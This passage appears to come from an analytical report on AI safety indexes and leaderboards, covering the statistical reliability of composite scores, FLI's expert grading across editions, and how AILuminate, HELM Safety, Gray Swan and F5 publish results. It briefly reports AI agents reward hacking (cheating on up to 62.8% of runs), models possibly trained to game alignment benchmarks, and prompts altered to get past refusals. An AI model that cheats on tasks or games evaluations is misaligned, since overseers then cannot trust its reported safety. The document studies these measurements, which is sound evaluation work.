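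$G$ is also roughly the correlation to expect between this index and a second one built from four other scaffolds and four other benchmarks of the same general kind. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.251 means the two indexes would rank about 58% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Using more benchmarks makes the average more reliable. With eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, Gringras projected a $G$ of 0.51, which would raise the share to about 67%.

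The 95% interval for $G$ runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the order could be anywhere from meaningless to good enough for many purposes. At the upper end, two indexes would agree on about 84% of pairs.

The interval is this wide mainly because the calculation needs complete results, and only five models had them. Gringras redrew those five at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated $G$ each time. But five models can form only 126 different sets, and about a third of the draws leave out Opus. The other four models have similar averages, so the draws without Opus contain little difference to measure. $G$ was above 0.70 in 18.4% of the draws. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, and a method that could include Gemini gave 0.37, but both intervals still started at zero.

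Gringras concludes that a single composite score is not a defensible basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. This is reasonable for users who should require evidence that the index is reliable before relying on it, such as regulators. But the data don't show that composites are unreliable. A buyer with no better information would still do slightly better using an index with a $G$ of 0.25 than choosing at random.

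The figure also doesn't apply to the Artificial Analysis index, because Gringras averaged four quite different properties, and only one of the benchmarks included any harmful requests. Nearly all the Artificial Analysis evaluations concern when a model should refuse, so their rankings probably agree more closely and their $G$ is probably higher. The company could calculate $G$ from the component scores, and with 56 models on its launch chart, it could get a much narrower interval than Gringras did with five.

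### A revised estimate

The June 2026 version of Gringras's study estimated $G$ at 0.000, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.752. An estimate of exactly zero usually means that the calculated variance was negative, which a true variance can't be, so the software replaced it with zero. It doesn't mean that the models were equally safe.

By October, Gringras had excluded 2,696 of the original 62,808 records. Of these, 2,000 were sycophancy answers labeled as Gemini 3 Pro's that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 625 answers were empty, 66 GPT-5.2 records had a prompt from a different question, and the judge could not score the remaining five. Removing the mislabeled Gemini answers left Gemini 3 Pro without a sycophancy score and reduced the calculation to five models.

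The October version also gives the result without these exclusions, which is again 0.00 with an interval up to 0.75. Readers can therefore see that $G$ changed because of the corrected data rather than a new formula. Few of the ranking publishers discussed so far made the cause of a revision so easy to check.

A paper from November 2026 still cites the study for "near-zero" generalizability. That description matches the June estimate but not the October one, and it leaves out the intervals around both. Even the June data, which covered five or six models, could not rule out fairly good reliability.

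Gringras also compared multiple-choice questions with the same questions in open-ended form, and the result for BBQ changed more than $G$ did. In June, models appeared 16.2 percentage points less biased on BBQ when they answered without options, but in October the difference was 4.8 points. The equivalent gap for sycophancy stayed at 19.6 points.

### One score or several

The best argument for a composite score is that people choosing a model will combine the separate scores anyway, probably without saying how they weight them and perhaps weighting them differently each time. A published formula at least lets others criticise the weights. Artificial Analysis calls its Intelligence Index a more useful summary for comparing language models than any other metric, but warns that it may not suit every use.

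Averaging can also reduce noise. If five tests measure the same thing and each has an independent standard error of 2 points, their average has a standard error of about 0.9 points. This precision is less useful when the tests measure different things, because the average then measures a mixture that may not matter to anyone.

Developers who can choose their own benchmarks may report only the flattering results. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued for testing every major model on the same benchmarks. They cited a survey of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. They tested 24 models on five benchmarks. A common set of tests prevents developers from choosing flattering ones, whether the operators combine the five scores or publish them separately.

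Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and a report on each model. In November 2026, it gave Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for reward hacking. The first two are the chance that one attack gets past the model's safeguards, and the third is the share of ordinary tasks on which the model cheated. Their average, 6.6%, measures neither the chance of a successful attack nor the rate of cheating. The benchmarks also cover different numbers of models, 54 for chemical misuse and 20 for reward hacking, so a composite would have to leave out at least 34 models or guess their missing scores.

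A single score can also make it seem that "safety" has an agreed meaning. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an overall grade that weights each of its dimensions equally. EuroSafeAI's research covers political bias, the falsification of history, socially harmful requests and support for human rights. Artificial Analysis deliberately excludes ideological preference from its index. A model could therefore rank first in one index and near the bottom of the other even if neither contained an error.

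Gringras proposes replacing the single number with a table that has a row for each kind of safety and a column for each way of running the model. He would also report the "number needed to harm" beside the table, which is the number of requests that produce one extra unsafe answer compared with using the model directly. For map-reduce it was 14, which is easier to interpret than a difference of 7.3 points, although the "unsafe" answers here include factual mistakes and needless refusals.

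If an index's operators publish the component scores alongside the total, buyers can apply their own weights. Some buyers would do better to set a minimum score than a weight. A company that requires a refusal rate of at least 90% would reject B however helpful it is, while one that requires 85% can accept both models and choose the more helpful one. With 400 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval around B's 88% runs from about 85% to 91%, so B's true rate might meet the 90% minimum.

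## The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute: expert grades across editions

The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies rather than models. The grades depend partly on a company's lobbying, treatment of whistleblowers and plans for controlling future systems. Only four of the index's 37 current indicators are safety benchmarks, so a company can rank low even if its models rarely give harmful answers.

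The scores also come from a different process, in which a panel of experts reads a file of evidence on each company and grades the company with letters.

### From evidence to a letter

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), staff collected system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as how they handle internal complaints. They sorted everything by indicator into grading sheets for the reviewers, who are mostly professors of machine learning and specialists in AI policy.

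The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Reviewers grade the domains they know best, giving each company a letter from A+ to F. The grades are meant to reflect fixed standards, so in principle every company could get an A. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters, so, unlike with university rankings, nobody can calculate the weight at which two companies would change places.

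The institute turns letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use, where A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and F is 0. If $g_{rd}$ is reviewer $r$'s grade for a company in domain $d$, and $n_d$ reviewers graded that domain, the company's overall score is

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{rd}\right)$$

Every domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. The institute then converts the score back to a letter, apparently by rounding down. In the first edition, a score of 1.55 became a D+ (1.3), although it was closer to a C- (1.7).

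### Four editions

The table gives each company's rank, grade and score in every edition so far.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1: C, 2.13 | 1: C+, 2.64 | 1: C+, 2.67 | 1: C+, 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 3: D+, 1.32 | 2: C, 2.10 | 2: C+, 2.31 | 2: C, 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2: D+, 1.55 | 3: C-, 1.76 | 3: C, 2.08 | 3: C, 2.01 |
| Meta | 6: F, 0.65 | 5: D, 1.06 | 6: D, 1.10 | 4: D+, 1.32 |
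| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 4: D, 1.11 | 6: F, 0.62 | 5: D, 1.12 | 5: D-, 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 8: D-, 0.98 | 6: D-, 0.87 |
| xAI | 5: D-, 0.75 | 4: D, 1.23 | 4: D, 1.17 | 7: F, 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 7: F, 0.37 | 7: D, 1.02 | 8: F, 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 9: F, 0.33 |

The institute changed something about the method each time.

| Edition | Indicators | Reviewers | Companies | Survey |
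|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 7 | 6 | xAI and Zhipu AI answered the questions; three companies pointed to public sources; OpenAI declined |
| July 2025 | 33, after a redesign | 6: one joined, two left | 7: DeepSeek joined | Respondents included OpenAI and xAI |
| December 2025 | 35: four added, two dropped | 8: two joined | 8: Alibaba Cloud joined | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai answered |
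| July 2026 | 37: two added | 7: one joined, two left | 9: Mistral joined | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered |

The index has kept its six domains across editions, though some changed names and lobbying moved from one domain to another and back. Four reviewers have served on every panel: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell.

New entrants didn't push any company down the ranking, because all three came last in their first edition. Among companies already in the index, Kendall's tau between successive editions was 0.60, then 0.90, then 0.64. The same three companies have taken the top three places in every edition, so most of the movement was lower in the ranking.

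### OpenAI overtakes Google DeepMind

The only change near the top came in July 2025, when OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. The institute's press release was headlined *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Both companies' scores had risen, Google DeepMind's by 0.21 points and OpenAI's by 0.78.

Some of this reflects what OpenAI did. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI with answering the survey in detail and being the only company to publish its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI had declined the survey for the first edition, when the institute took one "grade step" off the transparency grade of any company that didn't engage. Even if a step meant a whole point, the penalty lowered OpenAI's overall score by at most 0.17 points, less than the 0.23 points by which it trailed Google DeepMind.

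Changes in method probably contributed too. In 2024 Google DeepMind led OpenAI by 0.82 points in the current harms domain, and reviewers noted that OpenAI's models were particularly easy to manipulate into giving harmful answers. For the next edition, the institute replaced its two tests of resistance to such manipulation with two others. OpenAI's grade in the domain rose from D+ to B, while Google DeepMind's stayed at C+. Given the range of scores each letter covers, this domain accounted for between a third and a half of the swing between the two companies. In December 2025 the institute dropped both newer tests because it could not repeat them on the latest models, and OpenAI's grade fell to C-. The tests may not fully explain these changes, since OpenAI had released new models in the meantime and reviewers had become concerned about chatbots' role in suicides.

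OpenAI has stayed ahead for two more editions, with different indicators and reviewers, which makes its second place more credible than a single result would. But the July 2025 figures alone can't show how much of its rise came from better conduct. The institute could have found out by having the new panel also grade the old evidence.

In the first edition, a small decision about method could also have changed OpenAI's rank. The institute had planned to add a third of a point to smaller companies' scores, on the grounds that industry leaders should meet higher standards, but it dropped this bonus. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) reports that dropping it did not affect the ranking. However, a third of a point on its overall score would have raised Zhipu AI from 1.11 to 1.44, ahead of OpenAI's 1.32. Elsewhere the institute describes the bonus as a third of a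 grade step. If a step is the 0.3 points between a C and a C+, the bonus was only 0.1 points and would not have changed the ranking.

### The Chinese companies rise and fall

Between July and December 2025, DeepSeek gained 0.65 points and Z.ai 0.50. No other company gained more than 0.32.

The July report warned that the index rewards self-governance and disclosure, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and noted that China already regulates advanced AI. Staff therefore added an explanation of Chinese law to the grading sheets for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), so that reviewers would not judge Chinese companies by American and British practices. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, also joined the panel.

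DeepSeek's largest gain was in information sharing, where it went from an F to 1.74. Reviewers gave it credit for contributing to national safety standards and for the incident reports that Chinese companies must file by law. A better-informed panel seems the most likely reason for much of the rise, since DeepSeek still had no published safety framework and had not answered the survey. If so, the new grade may have been fairer than the old one, but the change in grade is a poor measure of DeepSeek's progress.

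The July 2026 grading sheets still included the explanation of Chinese law, and Zeng was still on the panel, yet DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 points and Z.ai's by 0.24. The extra context can't explain both the earlier rise and this fall.

DeepSeek's rank hardly registered any of this. It was seventh with 0.37 points, seventh again with 1.02, and eighth with 0.47.

### Meta and xAI

In July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute listed both moves among its key findings, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) repeated them. The two companies had been nearly tied in December 2025, when 0.07 points separated xAI in fourth place from Meta in sixth.

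That edition gives each company's domain scores to two decimal places, so anyone can recalculate the ranking with one domain left out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the top three places whichever domain is omitted. Meta would rank fourth without the information sharing domain, and eighth and last without the safety frameworks domain. Z.ai would rank anywhere from fourth to sixth, depending on the domain omitted.

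xAI's score later fell by 0.52 points, nearly half its total, which is much more than breaking a tie would take. The two indicators that the institute had just added to the current harms domain, on safety incidents and military use, can explain little of the fall. Reviewers did criticise xAI over reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children, but xAI already had an F in that domain, with 0.57 points. Falling to zero there would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.1 points.

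Most of the drop in xAI's score probably came from information sharing, where its grade fell from C to D, and governance, where it fell from D to F. Together these lowered its score by between 0.24 and 0.40 points. xAI did not return the survey in 2026, after answering it for all three earlier editions. Its December governance grade had rested partly on its survey answers, which described an internal whistleblowing policy when it had no public one. Meta answered the survey in 2026 after leaving it blank in December. Its biggest improvement, from D- to D+, was also in information sharing.

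An index of accountability can reasonably count a company's refusal to answer against it. But a refusal also leaves reviewers with less evidence, so a lower grade doesn't establish that xAI's internal protections got worse. Other evidence points to real changes at both Meta and xAI. Reviewers credited Meta with more testing and a fuller safety framework, and found no meaningful safety team at xAI.

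### What the averages reveal about the reviewers

Outsiders cannot test how much the ranking depends on any one reviewer. They would have to remove each reviewer in turn and recalculate the scores, but the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential and does not publish their spread. The institute says confidentiality encourages candid assessment, which is a sensible concern when reviewers may work with the companies they grade or seek access from them.

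The decimal scores from December 2025 nevertheless indicate how many people graded each domain. Each letter grade is worth a whole number of tenths, so the average of three grades must be a whole number of tenths divided by three. All eight scores for current harms fit this pattern when rounded to two decimals. For example, Anthropic's 2.43 is 7.3 divided by 3, and xAI's 0.57 is 1.7 divided by 3. This would be very unlikely if more than three of the eight panel members had graded that domain. By the same reasoning, about four graded safety frameworks and five or six graded each of the other domains.

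With so few graders, one reviewer can change the order of companies with close scores. If one of the three reviewers had raised Meta's grade for current harms from D to C-, Meta's overall score would have risen by 0.04 points, enough to pass Z.ai. In July 2026, Z.ai led Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points, which is how much a company's overall score rises when one of five reviewers in a domain raises its grade from D to D+. Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI is far more secure, since one reviewer could erase it only by grading very differently from the others across many domains.

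The averages also suggest that reviewers disagreed. In December 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud both scored 0.00 for existential safety, so every reviewer must have given them an F. Meta scored 0.33, between an F and a D-, the lowest passing grade, so at least one reviewer must have failed it and at least one must have passed it.

In 2026 the panel also disagreed about how to grade missing evidence. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. More evidence-gathering by staff might not resolve this disagreement.

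Without revealing any reviewer's grades, the institute could publish a range for each score, or the lowest and highest rank each company gets when one unnamed reviewer is left out. The July 2026 report gives less detail than the previous one, with letter grades but no numerical scores for the domains.

### Comparing and correcting editions

The institute encourages readers to compare editions. In the December 2025 report, it argues that stable indicators make it possible to track companies over time, and in July 2026 it added a row of arrows showing which companies' grades had changed. By then, such comparisons had some support because 35 of the 37 indicators had been carried over. Comparisons between the first two editions are much weaker because the index was redesigned between them.

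The arrows show changes in letter grade, which makes them misleading near a grade boundary. OpenAI got a downward arrow for losing 0.03 points because its score fell from just above 2.3, the minimum for a C+, to just below. Google DeepMind lost 0.07 points and Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11, but neither got an arrow. OpenAI's grade is still a C+ in the text of the same report, but a C on the scorecard and the Future of Life Institute's website.

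Six of the seven reviewers in July 2026 had also served in December 2025, so the institute could publish the average grades of those six for both editions. Changes in panel membership could not explain any difference between those averages, though the reviewers might have become stricter. This would take less work than a recalculated series like the one the UN publishes for its development index, because experts would not have to grade old evidence again.

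The institute gives an email address for corrections. One correction to the first report shows why a dated list of changes would help. In a passage praising companies for offsetting their carbon emissions, the original file has "Meta and Meta", while a later file, with the date 27 May 2025 in its title, has "Anthropic and Meta". The error affected no score, but both covers are dated 11 December 2024, so a reader with only the cover date could not tell which version a citation refers to.

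### Mistral and open weights

Mistral, which lets anyone download the weights of many of its models, entered the index in last place. It objects that the institute's approach penalises open-weight developers.

Releasing a model's weights can count against a company in the index. One indicator covers whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, which it has little control over once the weights are public. In 2024 reviewers criticised Meta's release of its weights for this reason. The criticism is fair if open models enable enough harm to justify it, but experts disagree about how much harm they enable. The index also gives some credit for openness, because outside researchers can study the models, though two reviewers in December 2025 doubted that this credit was deserved.

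However, open weights explain little of Mistral's low rank. It got an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth. Raising its grade for current harms to a D would have added at most 0.17 points, enough to move it past DeepSeek but not xAI. Z.ai and DeepSeek also release weights, and both ranked higher. The institute's discussion of the index's limitations does not address the objection, but most of the reasons it gives for Mistral's grade are unrelated to open weights: Mistral had no published safety framework, did not return the survey and did poorly on safety benchmarks, and its leaders played down the risks of advanced AI.

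### An index that companies can contest point by point

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, also ranks companies, but uses a checklist instead of a panel's overall judgement. Its researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses, such as where its training data came from, and award a point for each yes. Before publishing, they let companies respond to their provisional scores, so a company can contest a specific question by producing the document that answers it. A C- from the AI Safety Index would be much harder to contest because it combines several people's private weightings of several indicators.

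The checklist has not made the ranking stable. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024 on the same 100 questions. But between those editions, the researchers began asking companies to submit reports instead of searching for the information themselves, and the number of companies grew from 10 to 14. For the 2025 edition, they rewrote many of the questions, and the average fell to about 40. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta went from first to last and AI21 Labs from fifth to first.

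Some of that fall was real, because companies had stopped disclosing some information. But new questions on subjects that companies had never been asked to report on would have lowered the average anyway. Because the index scores each question separately, readers can limit the comparison to unchanged questions, which the AI Safety Index's domain grades do not allow.

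## How running safety leaderboards publish grades, scores and updates

Readers can limit a comparison to unchanged questions only if leaderboard operators publish enough detail. The amount released varies widely among four leaderboards that test AI models directly. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, which gives each system a grade. Stanford's HELM Safety publishes scores in numbered releases. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker lists results for each hazard. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank models every month by a single security score.

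| | AILuminate | HELM Safety | Frontier Hazard Tracker | F5 Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Grade, overall and for each hazard | Score on each of five benchmarks, and their average | Separate rate on each benchmark | Score out of 100, and rank |
| Uncertainty | Warning in words | Readers can calculate it from the verdicts | No intervals on the front page | No intervals in the top ten |
| Version label | Version number and language | Release number | Date on each chart | Month |
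| Old results | Separate page for each version and language | Public folders going back to August 2024 | Dated report for each model | Monthly articles and a six-month chart of the top ten |
| Single test items | Practice prompts public, official prompts private | Verdict on every prompt public | Private | Not in the public table |
| Errors and changes | Support address | Readers can compare releases | Error-report link and dated changelog | Arrows beside some entries |

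### Grades relative to a reference system

AILuminate uses prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. Several judge models are used together to flag answers that break the rules. MLCommons compares a system's harmful-response rate with that of a reference system, which combines the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines five grades. The last column gives the cut-offs on one MLCommons results page, where the reference rate works out at about 21.7%.

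| Grade | Definition | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 10.9% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 10.9% to 32.6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 32.6% to 65.1% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | Above 65.1% |

The official test has 12,000 prompts. Here is how four imaginary systems would do with these cut-offs:

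| System | Harmful answers | Rate | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 0.2% | Very Good |
| B | 1,290 | 10.75% | Very Good |
| C | 1,320 | 11.0% | Good |
| D | 3,840 | 32.0% | Good |

B and C get different grades because of a difference of 30 answers in 12,000, or 0.25 points. The standard error of that difference is 0.4 points, so two equally safe systems would differ by 0.25 points or more over half the time. A and B get the same grade, although B gave 54 times as many harmful answers as A.

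The unrounded cut-off is 10.85%. If B's true rate is 10.75%, its grade would drop to Good in about 36% of tests with a new set of 12,000 prompts. Grades for single hazards are even less stable, because each uses roughly 1,000 prompts and has a standard error of about one percentage point near this cut-off.

B's grade could also change without a new test of B. If MLCommons switched to reference models with a rate of 20%, the cut-off would drop to 10% and B's grade would fall to Good. The UN had the opposite problem with its development index, where the boundaries stayed fixed while the formula changed. One advantage of a relative standard is that an overly strict judge also raises the reference rate, which cancels out part of the judge's error.

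MLCommons warns of "significant uncertainty" from judge errors, the choice of prompts and variation in a system's answers. It also says that higher and lower grades indicate significantly different levels of safety, which is untrue of B and C. An asterisk beside any grade whose confidence interval crosses a cut-off would fix this without making the table harder to read.

In September 2025 the English results covered 15 systems, all built on models from 2024. Four were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The table lists systems alphabetically within each grade, so it leaves 35 of the 105 pairs of systems unranked. Two Mistral models appear twice, graded Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output. Listing both versions makes clear whether a grade describes the model or the whole product.

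MLCommons also requires anyone who states a system's grade to give the language, the benchmark's full name and version number, and the date they looked up the grade. A reader who later finds the grade in an advertisement can then tell which test produced it. The consortium tested only open-weight models for its draft benchmark of resistance to attacks, version 0.5, and left out the models' names. This keeps others from quoting a ranking based on an unfinished method.

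### Numbered releases and verdicts on every prompt

Stanford CRFM, the center that runs HELM Safety, keeps past releases in public folders. These include two trial versions from August and September 2024, version 1.1.0 from February 2025 and version 1.7.0 from May 2025. For version 1.7.0, the center posted the results and the settings for each run (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The new runs in that release cover three models, Qwen3 235B and two from the company Writer (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Another file matches each run to its original batch, which suggests that the center reused earlier runs for the older models. If so, an older model could have lost places in version 1.7.0 only to the three new models.

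Kaiyom and colleagues listed 321 HarmBench requests in version 1.0, while the results from version 1.17.0 cover 400. Either the test grew or the first figure described only part of it, and the release numbers don't show which. Because the old files are public, anyone can check which requests each release used and compare scores on the requests that appear in both.

Stanford AIMS publishes the 32,400 HarmBench verdicts from version 1.17.0 in a table of 81 models by 400 requests. It does the same for the 450 prompts in *XSTest*.

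Outsiders can use the verdicts to work out rank ranges, which the leaderboard doesn't print. The 81 models form 3,240 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction requires a gap of about 4.3 standard errors to separate two models. A reader who knows only the rates and treats the answers as independent needs a gap of about nine points to separate two models with rates near 10%. A paired test on the verdicts needs only 17 additional failures, a gap of just over four points, if the less safe model also fails every request that the safer one fails.

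Outsiders can also drop the copyright requests, which caused most of the variation in Zhang's experiment, and see which models change rank. Or they can look for requests that every model refuses, which lower all the harmful-response rates but don't help rank the models.

AIMS has fitted a Rasch model to the data, a method from educational testing that resembles the Bradley-Terry model used by Chatbot Arena. Each model has a safety level $\theta$ and each request a difficulty $z$, and the chance of a safe answer is

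$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-z)}}$$

AIMS fitted these values to 80% of the verdicts and used them to predict the other 20%. In random pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer from that 20%, the fitted model gave the safe answer the higher probability of being safe 92% of the time. A single scale therefore describes HarmBench results fairly well. But much of that success could come from separating very safe models from very unsafe ones, or easy requests from hard ones, so it doesn't show that models ranked next to each other are in the right order.

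AIMS marks both tests as saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best models well. One of the 81 models got the same verdict, presumably "safe", on all 400 HarmBench requests. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional harmful answers, since a model that answers harmfully 0.7% of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing all 400.

Complete files also show which verdicts are missing. When Kaiyom and colleagues were choosing judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73% of one weak model's HarmBench answers, often because it refused to grade harmful text. Suppose a model gives 200 harmful answers to 321 requests, a rate of 62%, and the judge refuses to grade the worst 87. If the operators leave those answers out of the calculation, the rate falls to 48% and the model looks safer. Kaiyom and colleagues chose two judges that rarely failed, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and averaged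 their scores.

They also published results for nine models on a harsher version of HarmBench, with prompts altered to get past refusals. GPT-4 Turbo fell from third on the direct requests to sixth on the altered ones, and Llama 3 8B rose from sixth to third. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.61, with seven of 36 pairs of models reversed, although some of the models were less than a point apart on the harsher test. A buyer worried about determined attackers would want the ranking from the harsher test, but the leaderboard's HarmBench scores come from the direct requests.

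### Separate hazards and private prompts

Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 without an overall score, unlike the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which appeared the same day. News reports still gave a ranking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) both led with the tracker's reward-hacking test, which measures how often AI agents cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

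Sampling error could not plausibly reverse the order of those two. Smaller gaps are harder to judge, because the test has only 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model. Gemini 4 Neon could have scored 8.0% by always cheating in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or by cheating occasionally in all of them.

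To judge how Neon would behave on other tasks, readers need to know which case is true. In the first case, the standard error is about 5.5 points, and Neon's 7.2-point gap from GPT-6.2 Astra could easily be due to the choice of scenarios. In the second, it is about 2.4 points, and the gap is significant in a single test. Publishing a rate for each scenario would show which case is true without revealing the tasks.

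Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Other operators are also keeping more of their test material private. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that evaluations with private test sets or held-out answers made up 60% of its Intelligence Index, the first time they had been a majority. Operators of knowledge tests can publish the questions and withhold only the answers. Withholding only the answers doesn't work for tests of refusal, because anyone who sees a request for help with a weapon already knows that the right response is to refuse.

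Publishing a benchmark's prompts can make its scores hard to interpret. HarmBench's requests, for example, have been online since 2024, so readers of its leaderboard can't tell whether today's high scores mean that models have become safer in general or only that developers trained them on these requests.

Private prompts give only partial protection. To test a closed model, an operator normally has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them, as developers can with prompts from Chatbot Arena. Developers can also write similar prompts and train on those. In a related point, Ajeya Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

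Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a private prompt is really harmful, whether two prompts are nearly identical or whether the judge misread an answer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell could swap the scorers of five benchmarks only because they had the prompts. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes Gray Swan as a security company, and the company's changelog lists a version of Nvidia's Nemotron that carries Gray Swan's own name. This makes outside checks more valuable. Gray Swan has an independence policy, but the policy doesn't enable readers to recalculate scores.

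As a compromise, AILuminate publishes 12,000 practice prompts and keeps its 12,000 official prompts private. Critics can inspect the practice prompts and argue about what counts as harmful. Comparing a system's results on the two sets could also reveal whether its developer trained on the practice prompts. If MLCommons drew both sets from the same pool and a system gives unsafe responses to about 10% of prompts, its rates on the two sets should differ by no more than roughly 0.8 percentage points 95% of the time. A much lower rate on the practice prompts would suggest such training. This check wouldn't catch training that improved both scores equally.

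The operator of a private benchmark could also publish its verdicts with a code number in place of each prompt. Readers could then run paired tests and calculate rank ranges. Checking the judge would still require the answers, which the operator could give to an outside auditor or publish after retiring a set of prompts.

Gray Swan discloses more about changes than about its prompts. It invites readers to report errors, dates the measurements on each chart, and lets anyone reuse its charts and their data. The first changelog entry after the launch, dated 2 December, combined new results, chart updates and a credit to Meta on the reward-hacking test. Labelling each item as a data update, a method change or a correction would show readers immediately whether any old figure had changed.

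### New entrants and rescored models at F5

F5 acquired CalypsoAI, which had a large library of attacks on AI models. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* describes adding more than 10,000 attack prompts to the library each month. The Comprehensive AI Security Index, or CASI, combines the results of many attacks and accounts for how sophisticated an attack must be to succeed. F5 also sells software that filters what models receive and produce, and a service that attacks customers' AI systems to find weaknesses. F5 announced in February 2026 that the methods behind that service feed into the leaderboard. Low scores help to sell both products, though this doesn't show that the scores are biased.

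In a monthly table, the effects of new scores and of a new list of models on a model's rank add up exactly:

$$\text{change in rank} = \Delta C + E - D$$

Here $\Delta C$ is the change in how many of the models listed in both months rank ahead of the model, $E$ is the number of new models ahead of it, and $D$ is the number of removed models that used to be ahead of it. A positive total means the model fell in rank.

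The July and August figures below come from two F5 Labs articles, *Adversarial Tales* (2026) and *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026). A dash means the model was new the following month or the articles don't give the figure.

| Model | July score | July rank | August score | August rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 98.01 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 1 | 97.62 | 2 |
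| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.54 | 2 | 97.40 | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 83.68 | 4 | – | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.58 | – | 74.65 | 24 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | – | 70.28 | – |

Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 each gained more than four points but fell one place because Fable 5, new in August, entered above them. Fable 5 and another new model, Claude Opus 5, also entered above Nemotron, which fell only one place because Claude Opus 4.8, third in July, was no longer ahead of it. F5 had either removed Opus 4.8 or scored it below Nemotron, and only the full tables could show which.

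Haiku placed second in July because Sonnet 5 had just entered with 93.08 and Haiku's own score had slipped from 93.63 in June to 92.54. With its June score, Haiku would have stayed ahead of Sonnet. F5 added a new kind of attack to the test in July, which may explain the lower score. Opus 4.8 also lost about two points, but it would have been third with either score.

All four models with a published score in both months scored higher in August, Grok 4.3 by 54 points and GLM-5.2 by 28. The gap to a perfect 100 shrank to about 35% of its earlier size for Sonnet, Haiku and Grok, and to 47% for GLM. Anthropic and xAI are very unlikely to have improved older models by such similar proportions in the same month. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so its developer couldn't have quietly replaced every copy. A change in the test, the scoring or the way F5 ran the models is a much better explanation, but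 the August article doesn't mention one.

The four models kept the same order, so readers who looked only at the ranking would have noticed no change. Comparing scores across the two months, however, could badly mislead them. Grok 4.5 entered in August with 45.20, which was 25 points below Grok 4.3's score of 70.28 on the same test. Compared with Grok 4.3's July score, 45.20 would look like a gain of 29 points. F5 correctly compared the two August scores in its article.

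Scores near the top of the table have since become closer. On 23 November 2026, 1.53 points separated Grok 4.7 High in third place from Claude Sonnet 5.5 in ninth, and 0.01 points separated sixth from seventh. A drop as large as Opus 4.8's between June and July would have moved Grok 4.7 High from third to ninth.

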